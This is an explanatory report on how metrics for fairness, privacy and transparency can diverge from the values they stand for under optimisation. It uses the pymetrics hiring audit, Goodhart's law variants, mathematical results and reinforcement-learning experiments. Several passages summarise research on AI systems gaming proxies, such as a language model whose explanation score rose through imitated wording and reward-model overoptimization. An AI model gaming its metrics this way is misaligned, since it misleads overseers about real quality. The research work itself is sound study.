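# Metrics for Fairness, Privacy and Transparency in AI, and How Optimising Them Can Erode the Values They Stand For

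## What it means to measure a human value

AI companies, and the regulators and auditors who check them, often describe fairness, privacy and transparency with numbers. A fairness score may compare how often a system approves people from different groups. A privacy budget limits how much one person's data can change what a system releases, and a fidelity score measures how closely a simplified explanation of a model matches the model's outputs. Each number captures only part of the value it stands for, and the match between the number and the value can get worse once someone works to improve the number, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

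The company pymetrics, now part of the hiring-software firm Harver, has job applicants play short online games and recommends some applicants to employers based on how they played. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent "bias audit" of such tools, and in July 2025 the auditing firm BABL AI completed one on applicants from 2024. pymetrics' summary for applicants, *Understanding Your Assessment* (2025), gives each racial group's selection rate, the share of the group that received the positive decision. The rate was 59.0% for Black applicants, 57.1% for White, 54.2% for Hispanic or Latino and 53.9% for Asian applicants. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest group's rate, and the lowest is 0.539 / 0.590, or 0.914. US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (the "four-fifths rule"). Since every ratio was above 0.9, the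 company tells applicants that its tools are "fair and unbiased".

BABL AI was more careful. It states in its report, which pymetrics attaches to the summary, that the audit did not certify the model as "bias-free". The auditors looked at race and gender but not at age, disability or other protected categories. The racial comparison covers only about a third of applicants, because the other 317,513 had no race on record. The overall "pass" is also weaker than it seems, because if a ratio had fallen below 0.8, the company would only have had to supply a justification.

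The score therefore supports only the claim that the tool recommended the large racial groups at similar rates among 2024 applicants of known race, with all the jobs pooled together. That isn't enough to establish whether the tool treated them fairly.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, here "recommend" and "do not recommend". It usually gives each case a score first and then applies a threshold, the cut-off above which the decision is positive. By default pymetrics puts the threshold at the 50th percentile, and employers can move it. Moving it can change the impact ratio even though the model stays the same. For that reason the company tests new models at both the 50th and the 70th percentile, according to Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), who audited the tool in 2020. (pymetrics paid for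 that audit and some of its staff are co-authors, though the university team kept control of the methods and results.)

A positive decision can be right or wrong. A true positive is a recommended applicant who really could do the job, and a false positive is a recommended applicant who could not. False negatives are suitable people whom the tool turned down; true negatives are unsuitable people whom it turned down. The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the outcome being predicted, in this case suitability. With invented numbers for two groups of 100 applicants:

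| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants (base rate) | 40 (40%) | 40 (40%) |
| Recommended (selection rate) | 50 (50%) | 50 (50%) |
| True positives | 30 | 20 |
| False positives | 20 | 30 |
| False negatives | 10 | 20 |
| True negatives | 40 | 30 |
| Suitable applicants recommended (true positive rate) | 75% | 50% |
| Unsuitable applicants recommended (false positive rate) | 33% | 50% |

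The selection rates are equal, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But a suitable person in group A has a 75% chance of a recommendation, while an equally suitable person in group B has a 50% chance. For group B, the tool does no better than a coin toss. The impact ratio cannot reveal this problem because its formula does not include suitability.

### From a value to a number

The value at stake in this case is fair treatment. In this report, a value is what people care about before anyone has defined it as a quantity. A construct, such as fairness or suitability for a job, is a quality that people cannot observe directly and must infer from measurements. A metric is a quantity computed from data or from a system and used to stand for a value or construct, as the impact ratio stands for fairness.

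A proxy is anything measured in place of what one wants to know. Every fairness, privacy or transparency metric is a proxy for a value, and the systems evaluated with these metrics can also rely on proxies. An employer wants to hire people who will do the job well, but nobody can measure that in advance. Instead, pymetrics has 50 to 100 of the employer's current high performers play its games, trains a model on their play, and looks for applicants who play the way they do. Resemblance to these employees is a proxy for future performance. The employer identifies its high performers from its own performance ratings, which are also a proxy.

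A metric can be a target that someone tries to improve, or a constraint that a system must meet while something else is optimised. At pymetrics, the target is predictive performance and the impact ratio is a constraint. According to Wilson and colleagues, the company tests candidate models on a separate set of typically more than 10,000 past players, with equal proportions from each group. It then deploys the best-performing model with a ratio above 0.8. If no model qualifies, it revises its choice of employees or gives up. Under a pure constraint like this, a ratio of 0.81 is as good as one of 0.99.

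The auditors found that pymetrics' code did what the company claimed. They fed it manipulated training data and could not get a biased model past the check. But they had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or the choice of metric, and they did not examine whether the company's games measure anything that matters at work.

Frida Polli, then the company's chief executive, told TechTarget that an algorithm above the four-fifths line is "basically free of bias" and compared the check to an emissions test on a car. An emissions test measures the pollutants that the law limits, but an impact ratio measures only a gap in selection rates. Unfair treatment can occur without such a gap, as it does in the table above.

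### Construct validity

Social scientists have long worked on this problem, because they study things they can't measure directly, like intelligence and political ideology. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied social scientists' methods to AI. They argue that every measurement of such a construct rests on assumptions, and that many of the harms people attribute to algorithms come from a mismatch between the construct and the measure chosen for it. One of their examples is a type of model that picks patients for extra medical help. The designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs and used the cost of care as a proxy. Black patients had worse access to care, so their care had cost less than that of equally ill White patients, and only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black.

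Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is said to capture. Jacobs and Wallach insist that it is always a matter of degree and never a box to tick. They divide it into seven aspects:

- **Face validity:** do the measurements look plausible?
- **Content validity:** do they cover the whole construct, and only that?
- **Convergent validity:** do they agree with other, already validated measures of it?
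- **Discriminant validity:** do they pick up other constructs by accident?
- **Predictive validity:** do they predict related things that did not go into them?
- **Hypothesis validity:** do they support what people already have reason to believe about the construct?
- **Consequential validity:** what happens when people use them?

The framework is still in use. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies it to language models that act as judges of other systems' output.

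The impact ratio looks plausible, since large gaps in selection rates are a reasonable concern, but it covers little of what fairness involves. It doesn't measure whether the games are relevant to the job, whether similar applicants get similar results, or whether a rejected applicant can contest the decision. A deeper problem is that people hold conflicting ideas of what fairness is. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists called it unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than White defendants. The vendor called it fair because a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending in both groups. These descriptions could both be true of one system. The two sides disagreed about values, and the statistics made that harder for outsiders to see. A developer who measures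 fairness should at least state which idea of it the metric represents, which the phrase "fair and unbiased" does not do.

The evidence on agreement with other measures comes from the same vendor in earlier years. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 4 million applications that pymetrics screened between December 2018 and December 2022. Pooled across all jobs, every racial group's ratio was above 0.8. The paper also computes the ratio separately for each position that had enough applicants of known race, and finds that the tool had an adverse impact on Black applicants at 10.62% of positions. Those positions drew 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. Pooling can hide such differences completely. For example, if 100 Black and 100 White applicants apply for each of two jobs, the tool might recommend 70 Black and 40 White applicants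 for a warehouse job, and 40 Black and 70 White applicants for a finance job. The pooled ratio would be 1.0, even though the ratio at each job would be 0.57.

The impact ratio also depends on things other than the tool's behaviour. If an employer starts to recruit better-prepared candidates from one group, the ratio changes even if the model stays the same. In the 2018–2022 data, White applicants had the highest pooled selection rate (58.3%) and Black applicants the lowest (52.5%), but in the 2024 audit Black applicants had the highest. A similar change may explain this reversal. The models, jobs and applicants all changed in between, so the reversal does not prove that the metric is unreliable, but it does suggest that a single year's ratio is weak evidence about the tool itself.

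Prediction means that people who score well go on to do the job well, so it concerns the applicant's own score more than the ratio. Bommasani and colleagues could not check this because they had no outside measure of applicants' quality. pymetrics tracks the performance of people who were hired, but most of them had passed the tool's screening. Bana points out in HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026) that nobody can validate a screening tool without seeing how the rejected applicants would have performed. She suggests that employers advance a small random sample of them to find out.

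Bommasani and colleagues estimate that 11,513 more applications from Black applicants would have earned a recommendation if the positions with adverse impact had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group. Labelling a system "fair" can also have consequences. Jacobs and Wallach warn that organisations may adopt such a system without further scrutiny because they take its fairness as settled.

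### Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern

A metric that passes these checks today may fail them later, because people respond to being measured. The American psychologist Donald Campbell set out versions of this idea going back to 1969. He argued that the more heavily decision-makers rely on a social indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. He thought school test scores, for example, could be a good sign of achievement under normal teaching, but that they lose this value and damage the teaching when they become its goal.

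In the early 1970s, central banks began to steer inflation by setting targets for the money supply. The money supply can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure with the steadiest past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when policymakers start using it to control the economy. His later account, *Goodhart's law* (reposted in 2018), calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, without deeper analysis. Some support came later in a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* (1986), which reports a comparison of developed economies in which the targeted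 measure of money behaved differently from the untargeted ones in each country.

The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from a 1997 paper on British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who drew on the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. It is catchier than the originals, but also more sweeping. Goodhart spoke of a tendency, and of a relationship between two quantities. Campbell said that the more an indicator is used, the more it is corrupted. Neither said that every measure becomes worthless as soon as someone aims at it. The slogan also omits Campbell's second point, that the activity itself can suffer along with the indicator. Goodhart's observation that authorities also want to show success matters for audits, because they may go easy on people who manipulate a number if it makes the policy look good.

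For the screening tool, the original versions suggest that similar selection rates are some evidence of a fair process when nobody has arranged for them to be similar. The evidence is weaker when a company has discarded every model that failed the test, though how much weaker depends on what the company changed to pass.

### Imperfect and isolated definitions

In *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022) argue that the definitions of fairness, privacy and transparency accepted by AI researchers capture those values imperfectly, and that each was developed in isolation from the others. They call the present approach "fundamentally misguided" because the definitions give the false impression that a system has the values built in. They write that a system can score 100% on equality of selection rates, but that no such score exists for ethics.

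They sort the resulting problems into three kinds of tension. Some arise within a single value. Common definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once except in special cases, and people outside the field do not always accept them; in one survey the paper cites, respondents who better understood the requirement of equal selection rates tended to like it less. Differential privacy also leaves out part of what many people mean by privacy. It guarantees that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any output by at most a stated factor, but it does not restrict what data a company collects or what it does with the results.

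Values can also conflict with each other. The noise added to protect privacy can reduce a model's accuracy most for groups with little data, which is a fairness problem. Explanations of a model's decisions can help an attacker work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, so increasing transparency can reduce privacy.

The last kind is between a definition and the setting where it is used. The formulas are the same everywhere, but what counts as appropriate depends on the setting. Datta and colleagues draw a comparison with medicine, where the patient information a doctor may access differs between the hospital and the car on the way there. They want developers to choose and judge metrics within a particular setting, but admit they found no rigorous real-world example of anyone assessing a system this way.

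Their position paper collects other researchers' results and reports no new experiments. Those results support "imperfect" and "isolated" much better than they support "misguided". An imperfect metric can still expose a real problem. Bommasani and colleagues used the impact ratio, computed separately for each job, to find the adverse impact that the pooled figures had hidden.

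## How optimising a metric separates it from the value

Some models may pass pymetrics' check on the impact ratio because of luck in the test sample, or because of a change that affected only the ratio.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) by which optimisation can break the statistical link between a goal and its proxy. One case can involve several mechanisms, but their remedies differ, so it helps to consider them separately.

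### Four mechanisms

Regressional Goodhart comes from error in the metric, because picking the highest scores tends to pick those that error has inflated. Suppose a company builds 20 hiring models that all have a true impact ratio of 0.80, and tests them on a small sample, so that each measured ratio has a standard error of 0.05. On average, the highest measured ratio will be about 0.89, but that model's ratio will fall back to about 0.80 among new applicants. Picking this model does no harm, but reporting 0.89 would be wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact metric can avoid the effect. It is also the easiest form of Goodhart's law to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, recommends Bayesian statistics, which here means discounting a high score by the amount of luck it probably contains. Retesting the chosen model on new applicants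 also works.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the relationship between a metric and a value holds over the ordinary range but fails at the extremes. An auditor might explain a complex credit model with a list of rules and measure the list's fidelity to the model. Going from 5 rules to 15 raises fidelity and probably helps people understand the model. With 10,000 rules, fidelity may be close to 100%, but nobody can read the explanation. *Embedded Agency* describes this as harder to anticipate than noise, because the behaviour changes sharply once optimisation leaves the familiar range.

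The option that scores highest on a metric can also be so rare that it hardly shows up in past data. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a language model that answers a question in one of three ways, giving the first two answers 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The answers' true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their scores on an imperfect metric are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. When the model gives the answers at these frequencies, score and quality correlate positively, and the average quality is 0.74. A model that fully maximises the score will always give the third answer, which is the worst of the three.

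Noise and extremes can mislead someone who only chooses among existing options. Causal Goodhart arises when someone intervenes in the system and breaks the link between the metric and the goal. In the simplest case, they change the metric directly, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a transparency example from work by Wahi, in which an edit to a language model's prompt raised the alignment score for the model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The gain came from imitating wording, and the model identified defects no more precisely than before.

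Optimising a metric can also separate it from the value when the two are correlated because they share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of informative answers, which may be both longer and better than others. An automated judge may then learn to reward length, and a system optimised for the judge's score will produce longer answers of the same quality.

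Adversarial Goodhart involves other people or systems with their own goals. If a regulator asks companies for their privacy budgets, a company can report a lower budget by defining "one person's data" as one day of that person's activity, which doesn't make anyone's full record safer. Manheim and Garrabrant link this mechanism to Campbell's warning about corruption. They also include the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones.

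The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional category doesn't resemble what Goodhart's original law was about. Both points seem fair. The distinction between noise and gaming is still useful to an auditor, because a larger test sample reduces noise but doesn't correct for a company having redefined the quantity it reports.

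### Small errors and heavy tails

The simplest model of how much harm optimisation can do treats the metric M as the goal G plus an error. Suppose the goal and the error are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A candidate with M = 4 might have a goal of 4 and no error, a goal of 0 and an error of 4, or any other mix that adds up to 4. Because both parts have the same distribution, each accounts for half the score on average, so the expected goal is 2. If the variances differ, the goal's expected share of the score is its variance divided by the sum of the two variances.

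Under these assumptions, a higher score always means a higher expected value for the goal, but the expected gain in the goal is only half the gain in the score.

That changes if the error takes extreme values much more often than the goal does. In the right-hand column below, the goal is still normally distributed, but the error follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a similar hump in the middle and much heavier tails.

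| Score M | Expected goal with normal error | Expected goal with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 0.20 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the expected goal peaks at about 1 and then falls back towards 0, the average with no selection at all. A normal goal practically never reaches 10, while this error exceeds 10 about once in a thousand cases. A candidate with a score of 20 therefore almost certainly owes it to error. (The heavy-tailed error also has a larger variance, 3 instead of 1, but that isn't the cause. A normal error with a variance of 3 would make the expected goal a quarter of the score, which still rises without limit.)

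El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove several results of this type in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They compute the correlation between metric and goal within the top-scoring fraction of options, and work out how it changes as that fraction shrinks. They call Goodhart's law "weak" if the correlation goes to zero, so that further optimisation is useless, and "strong" if it turns negative, so that further optimisation is harmful. The results below assume that the error is independent of the goal and, for power laws (distributions with especially heavy tails), that the variance is finite.

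| Goal | Error | Result as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Correlation reaches zero and the expected goal levels off |
| Normal | Normal | Correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Correlation turns negative; the expected goal rises, then falls to its unselected average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the goal | Correlation goes to 1 |
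| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail than the goal | Correlation turns negative |

Optimisation is close to harmless in the normally distributed case. If metric and goal have an overall correlation of 0.98, their correlation among the selected cases stays clearly positive until selection is stricter than roughly four in a million. When the goal has the thicker tail, optimisation even improves the metric, because the very top scores come almost entirely from the goal.

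El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest how selective one can safely be when using a metric. If the correlation between metric and goal is 0.9, they would accept no fewer than about half of the options. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits fit a bounded goal with a power-law error, but they are far too strict for normal errors. Even in one of the paper's own examples with two power laws, selection starts to do damage only at about one in four million, while the rule would set the limit at one in 256.

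In their worst case, the error is no longer independent of the goal. It still averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thickest where the goal is lowest. Optimising the metric can then drive the expected goal to minus infinity. Something similar could happen with accountability metrics, since organisations with the worst practices have the most to gain from an extreme error in their favour.

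They illustrate the danger with a simulated recommendation system whose designers underestimate how strongly past recommendations influence a user's tastes. Across 100,000 possible settings of the algorithm, the designers' metric and the user's actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. But the setting that scored best on the metric had a satisfaction score of 986, while the highest available was 56,539. This is one artificial example, chosen to make the point, but it shows that a metric can correlate well with satisfaction in testing and still rank a poor option first.

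Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to depend on the goal throughout, and classify outcomes mainly by what happens to the goal itself:

- With no Goodhart effect, the metric stays informative and the expected goal approaches its maximum.
- In the benign form, the correlation goes to zero but the expected goal still approaches its maximum.
- In the weak form, the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
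- In the strong form, the expected goal falls to its minimum.

The terms are used differently than in the 2024 paper. A goal that falls back to its average was an instance of the strong law there but counts as weak here.

If the goal and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the expected goal among scores above a high threshold m is approximately m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c). With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this is m/2 again. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the outcome is benign if the goal varies more than the error. The formula suggests that in the jointly normal case it is enough for the metric to correlate positively with the goal initially, because a + c is the covariance between them.

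In their example of the strong form, the goal cannot go below zero, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is smallest. As the threshold rises, the expected goal falls faster if the error has a lighter tail, meaning a higher tail exponent. Raising the threshold from 10 to 100 divides the expected goal by about 100 if the exponent is 3, and by about 1,000 if it is 4. The way the error varies with the goal can therefore matter as much as the weight of its tail.

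Optimising a proxy is thus harmless in quite a few situations. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* adds a trivial but useful one, in which a metric is wrong by the same constant everywhere and so still ranks every option correctly. It is hard to tell which situation applies, because seeing the tail of the error requires some way to measure the goal. An auditor can at least examine a few of the top-scoring systems with a slower and better method to check whether they really are the best. Majka and El-Mhamdi also propose combining several metrics so that the errors partly cancel.

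### Goods that the metric leaves out

A metric can also fail because it omits something. Suppose an organisation divides 10 units of effort between a good that its metric covers, such as equal selection rates, and one that it does not, such as the relevance of its tests to the job. If it puts a units into the measured good and b into the unmeasured one, the metric is √a and the true value is √a + √b. Each extra unit of effort put into either good adds less than the one before.

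An even split of effort, (5, 5), gives a metric of 2.24 and a true value of 4.47. A manager who looks only at the metric will move all the effort to the measured good. This shift to (10, 0) raises the metric by 41% to 3.16 but lowers the true value by 29%, also to 3.16.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so past some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. The person gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot optimises it as far as possible.

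The first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were above that level, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

Ending at the minimum isn't necessarily a disaster, but the second theorem gives a condition under which it can be. The condition is "compactness", which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any such incomplete proxy can push true value below any given level exactly when compactness holds. Diminishing returns and rising costs are typical reasons for it to hold.

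The proviso matters in the example above, where effort on the unmeasured good cannot go below zero and the loss therefore stops at 3.16. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* makes this objection and adds that compactness excludes any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies plainly fail in such cases too. It proposes a condition called "Actual Balance", which requires that the starting point contains some of an omitted good and that every achievable state with the minimum of that good is worse than the starting point. Under this condition, complete optimisation of the proxy must leave things worse than they were at the start.

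The split (5, 5) meets this condition because it is worth 4.47, while the best state without the unmeasured good is worth only 3.16. An organisation that spends only one unit on each good does not meet it, because its true value is 2.00 and it would gain by optimising the metric all the way to (10, 0). A narrow metric is therefore more likely to help an organisation that has neglected everything than one that already has a reasonable balance.

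*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding the missing goods to the metric might not be enough, because the metric can still weigh them wrongly. If the organisation's metric were √a + 0.1√b, it would count both goods, but the organisation would score best by spending about 9.9 units on the first and 0.1 on the second, for a true value of 3.46. The paper's theorem states that a proxy of this kind can lead to any outcome in which no good can increase without another decreasing, including whichever of those outcomes people like least. The theorem establishes only that such proxies exist, and Cross and colleagues say they have no estimate of how likely one is to arise.

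In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The robot could hold all the omitted attributes constant, or the person could keep revising the proxy as the world changes, so that it always covers the attributes that matter most. Neth replies that both require knowledge of the things people could not measure in the first place, and prefers a policy of stopping when things seem to be getting worse. According to the paper's NeurIPS meta-review, one of the reviewers' concerns was whether the results apply to current real-world settings.

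### Experiments with reinforcement learning

Simulations give some idea of how often optimising a metric separates it from the value, which theorems show can happen. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. It suits these simulations because researchers can write down a true reward, train the system on a proxy and track both.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, built thousands of small artificial worlds, such as grids, branching trees and a path along a cliff. In each, they drew two random reward functions and treated one as the true reward. They blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, some close to the true reward and others far from it. As they optimised each proxy harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points.

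In about four cases out of five, fully optimising the wrong reward did not produce this fall. That share depends on the worlds and proxies the researchers chose to sample, so it is not an estimate of how often real metrics fail. The experiment does show that the fall can happen without an adversary or an elaborate trick.

Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically how optimising a proxy can separate it from the true reward. The behaviours available to the system form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that solid. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction through the interior improves both. When the system reaches a face, it has to turn and continue along the surface, and the new direction may reduce the true reward.

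The proposed remedy is to stop optimising early. Someone must first set an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The algorithm halts when further gains on the proxy are so small, relative to the change in behaviour, that some reward function within that angle would start to fall. In the experiments, this prevented every fall in the true reward but gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of environment. If the limit is set too low, the method no longer guarantees that the true reward won't fall. Early stopping is therefore useful mainly where a fall would do serious harm and someone has a decent idea of how wrong the metric is.

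Gao and colleagues had already used a fixed "gold" model in place of human judges and trained language models to score well on an imperfect copy of it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises their finding that the gold score first rises and then declines as the trained model moves away from its original behaviour.

In more recent work, this curve is one of several possibilities. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that pick the best of many outputs. Depending on conditions, true reward may improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. An auditor who waits for a peak could therefore miss a metric that did harm from the start.

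Researchers have also begun to sort proxy errors by the harm they do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that a proxy can stall training near a bad output by giving it a mediocre rating, even if it rates the best output higher. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a proxy that gives even a slight reward for an intermediate step can keep a system collecting that reward indefinitely without reaching the goal. A privacy programme that earns credit for each completed assessment might get stuck in a similar way. As a remedy, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a system against a set of plausible proxies instead of one.

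### What the models assume

The tail theorems describe scores that grow without limit, but an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, and pymetrics only needs 0.8. If most candidate models pass that threshold, it exerts little selection pressure. But the company still optimises predictive performance among the models that pass, and the constraint does not protect the parts of fairness that the ratio omits. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) argue in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* that anyone who builds a fairness constraint into an algorithm assumes that constraints are an exception to the law.

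The mathematics is also weakest on deliberate manipulation, the problem to which accountability metrics are most exposed. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave malicious actors out of their analysis, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may no longer hold once systems are capable enough to manipulate the proxy. Yet a company that reports a fairness score or a privacy budget often computes the number itself and benefits when it looks good.

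The most doubtful assumption is that the value is a single, well-defined quantity. In the model M = G + error, the error is undefined until G is defined. The vendor of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, and its critics had different ideas of fairness. Each idea gives a different G and so a different error, which means that optimising the same score could be benign by the vendor's standard and harmful by the critics'. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) describes fairness as "essentially contested" and suggests reading formal criteria as tests for particular kinds of unfairness.

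This objection weakens the argument about omitted goods less than it weakens the tail results. Correlations and expected values require a goal measured on a numerical scale, but Neth shows that Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states from worse to better, which can be incomplete. People can agree that (10, 0) is worse than (5, 5) without agreeing on how much worse. If they disagree even about the ranking, because some of them think fairness consists only of equal selection rates, no theorem about proxies can settle the disagreement.

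## Choosing a fairness metric

The vendor of COMPAS and its critics could each point to a fairness metric that supported their side. A choice of metric is easier to defend if the people making it start from the decision itself. They would first name the benefit or burden that the system distributes, then check that the outcome it predicts is the one that matters, state why groups differ in that outcome, and finally pick the metric that those assumptions support. The order matters because an error rate means little if it is measured against the wrong outcome.

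### Name the benefit or burden

Similar predictions can help or harm people, depending on their use. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) considers tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If a high-risk rating leads to higher bail or a longer sentence, a false positive harms the defendant. US federal courts use another tool, PCRA, to plan efforts to reduce reoffending. A high rating from PCRA can bring help, and a false negative means that someone misses out on it.

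Weerts and colleagues use three simplified cases. In hiring, a model picks applicants for a limited number of interviews, and all the applicants are qualified enough to benefit from one. In lending and disease detection, the benefit depends on whether the prediction is right. A loan helps people who can repay it and harms people who default. A preventive treatment has severe side effects, so it helps only people who would otherwise fall ill.

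### Check the outcome label

The label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. A poor label can spoil a system that passes a standard fairness test, as happened with the model that chose patients for extra medical help by predicting their costs. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and easier access to appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use commercial software to find suitable patients. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

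*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used tool at a large academic hospital. The main sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The tool used one year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to produce a risk score for the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers had the tool's inputs, scores and objective, and could compare the scores with patients' later costs and health.

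The scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients were also sicker than White patients by laboratory tests and blood pressure readings.

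Both results can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest worse access to care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors as possible reasons. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate Black patients' needs. Checking how accurately it predicts cost cannot reveal this problem, because cost is the wrong outcome to predict.

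To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure is better read as a measure of the bias than as a forecast, because the simulation used data on patients' actual illnesses, which no model would have in advance. The researchers also trained three new models that differed only in their label, and looked at the 3% of patients each ranked highest.

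| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share and made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Doctors had the final say on enrolment but corrected little of the bias. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that followed the tool's scores and ignored race.

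The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

A count of chronic conditions is a proxy too. People who seldom see a doctor get fewer diagnoses, so the count may miss some illness among Black patients. The study also adopts the health systems' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme. These problems don't make cost a better label, but they are reasons to compare several labels. An auditor may not need a huge dataset to do this. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses the same case to test a method called AEquity, which selects among the three labels with a sample of 1,024 patients.

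The same question applies to other systems. Recorded crime partly reflects where the police look, and supervisors' ratings of employees can reflect their prejudices.

### Four definitions of fairness

Once the label is acceptable, we can define the metrics in terms of it. Let Y be the true outcome, Ŷ the decision and A the person's group, where 1 means a positive outcome or decision. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the probability of a positive decision for someone in group a.

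- **Demographic parity** requires equal selection rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).
- **Equalized odds** requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for both y = 1 and y = 0.
- **Predictive parity** requires equal precision, which is the share of positive decisions that are correct: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b).
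- **Individual fairness** requires similar treatment of similar people: D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′). Here d measures how different two people are in relevant respects, M gives each person's probabilities of the possible decisions, and D measures how far apart those probabilities are.

Calibration is closely related to predictive parity but applies to scores. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score are equally likely to have a positive outcome, whatever their group. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the tool's scores were calibrated for cost but not for health. Chouldechova notes that a calibrated score can still violate predictive parity at a particular threshold, because the groups' scores may be spread differently above it.

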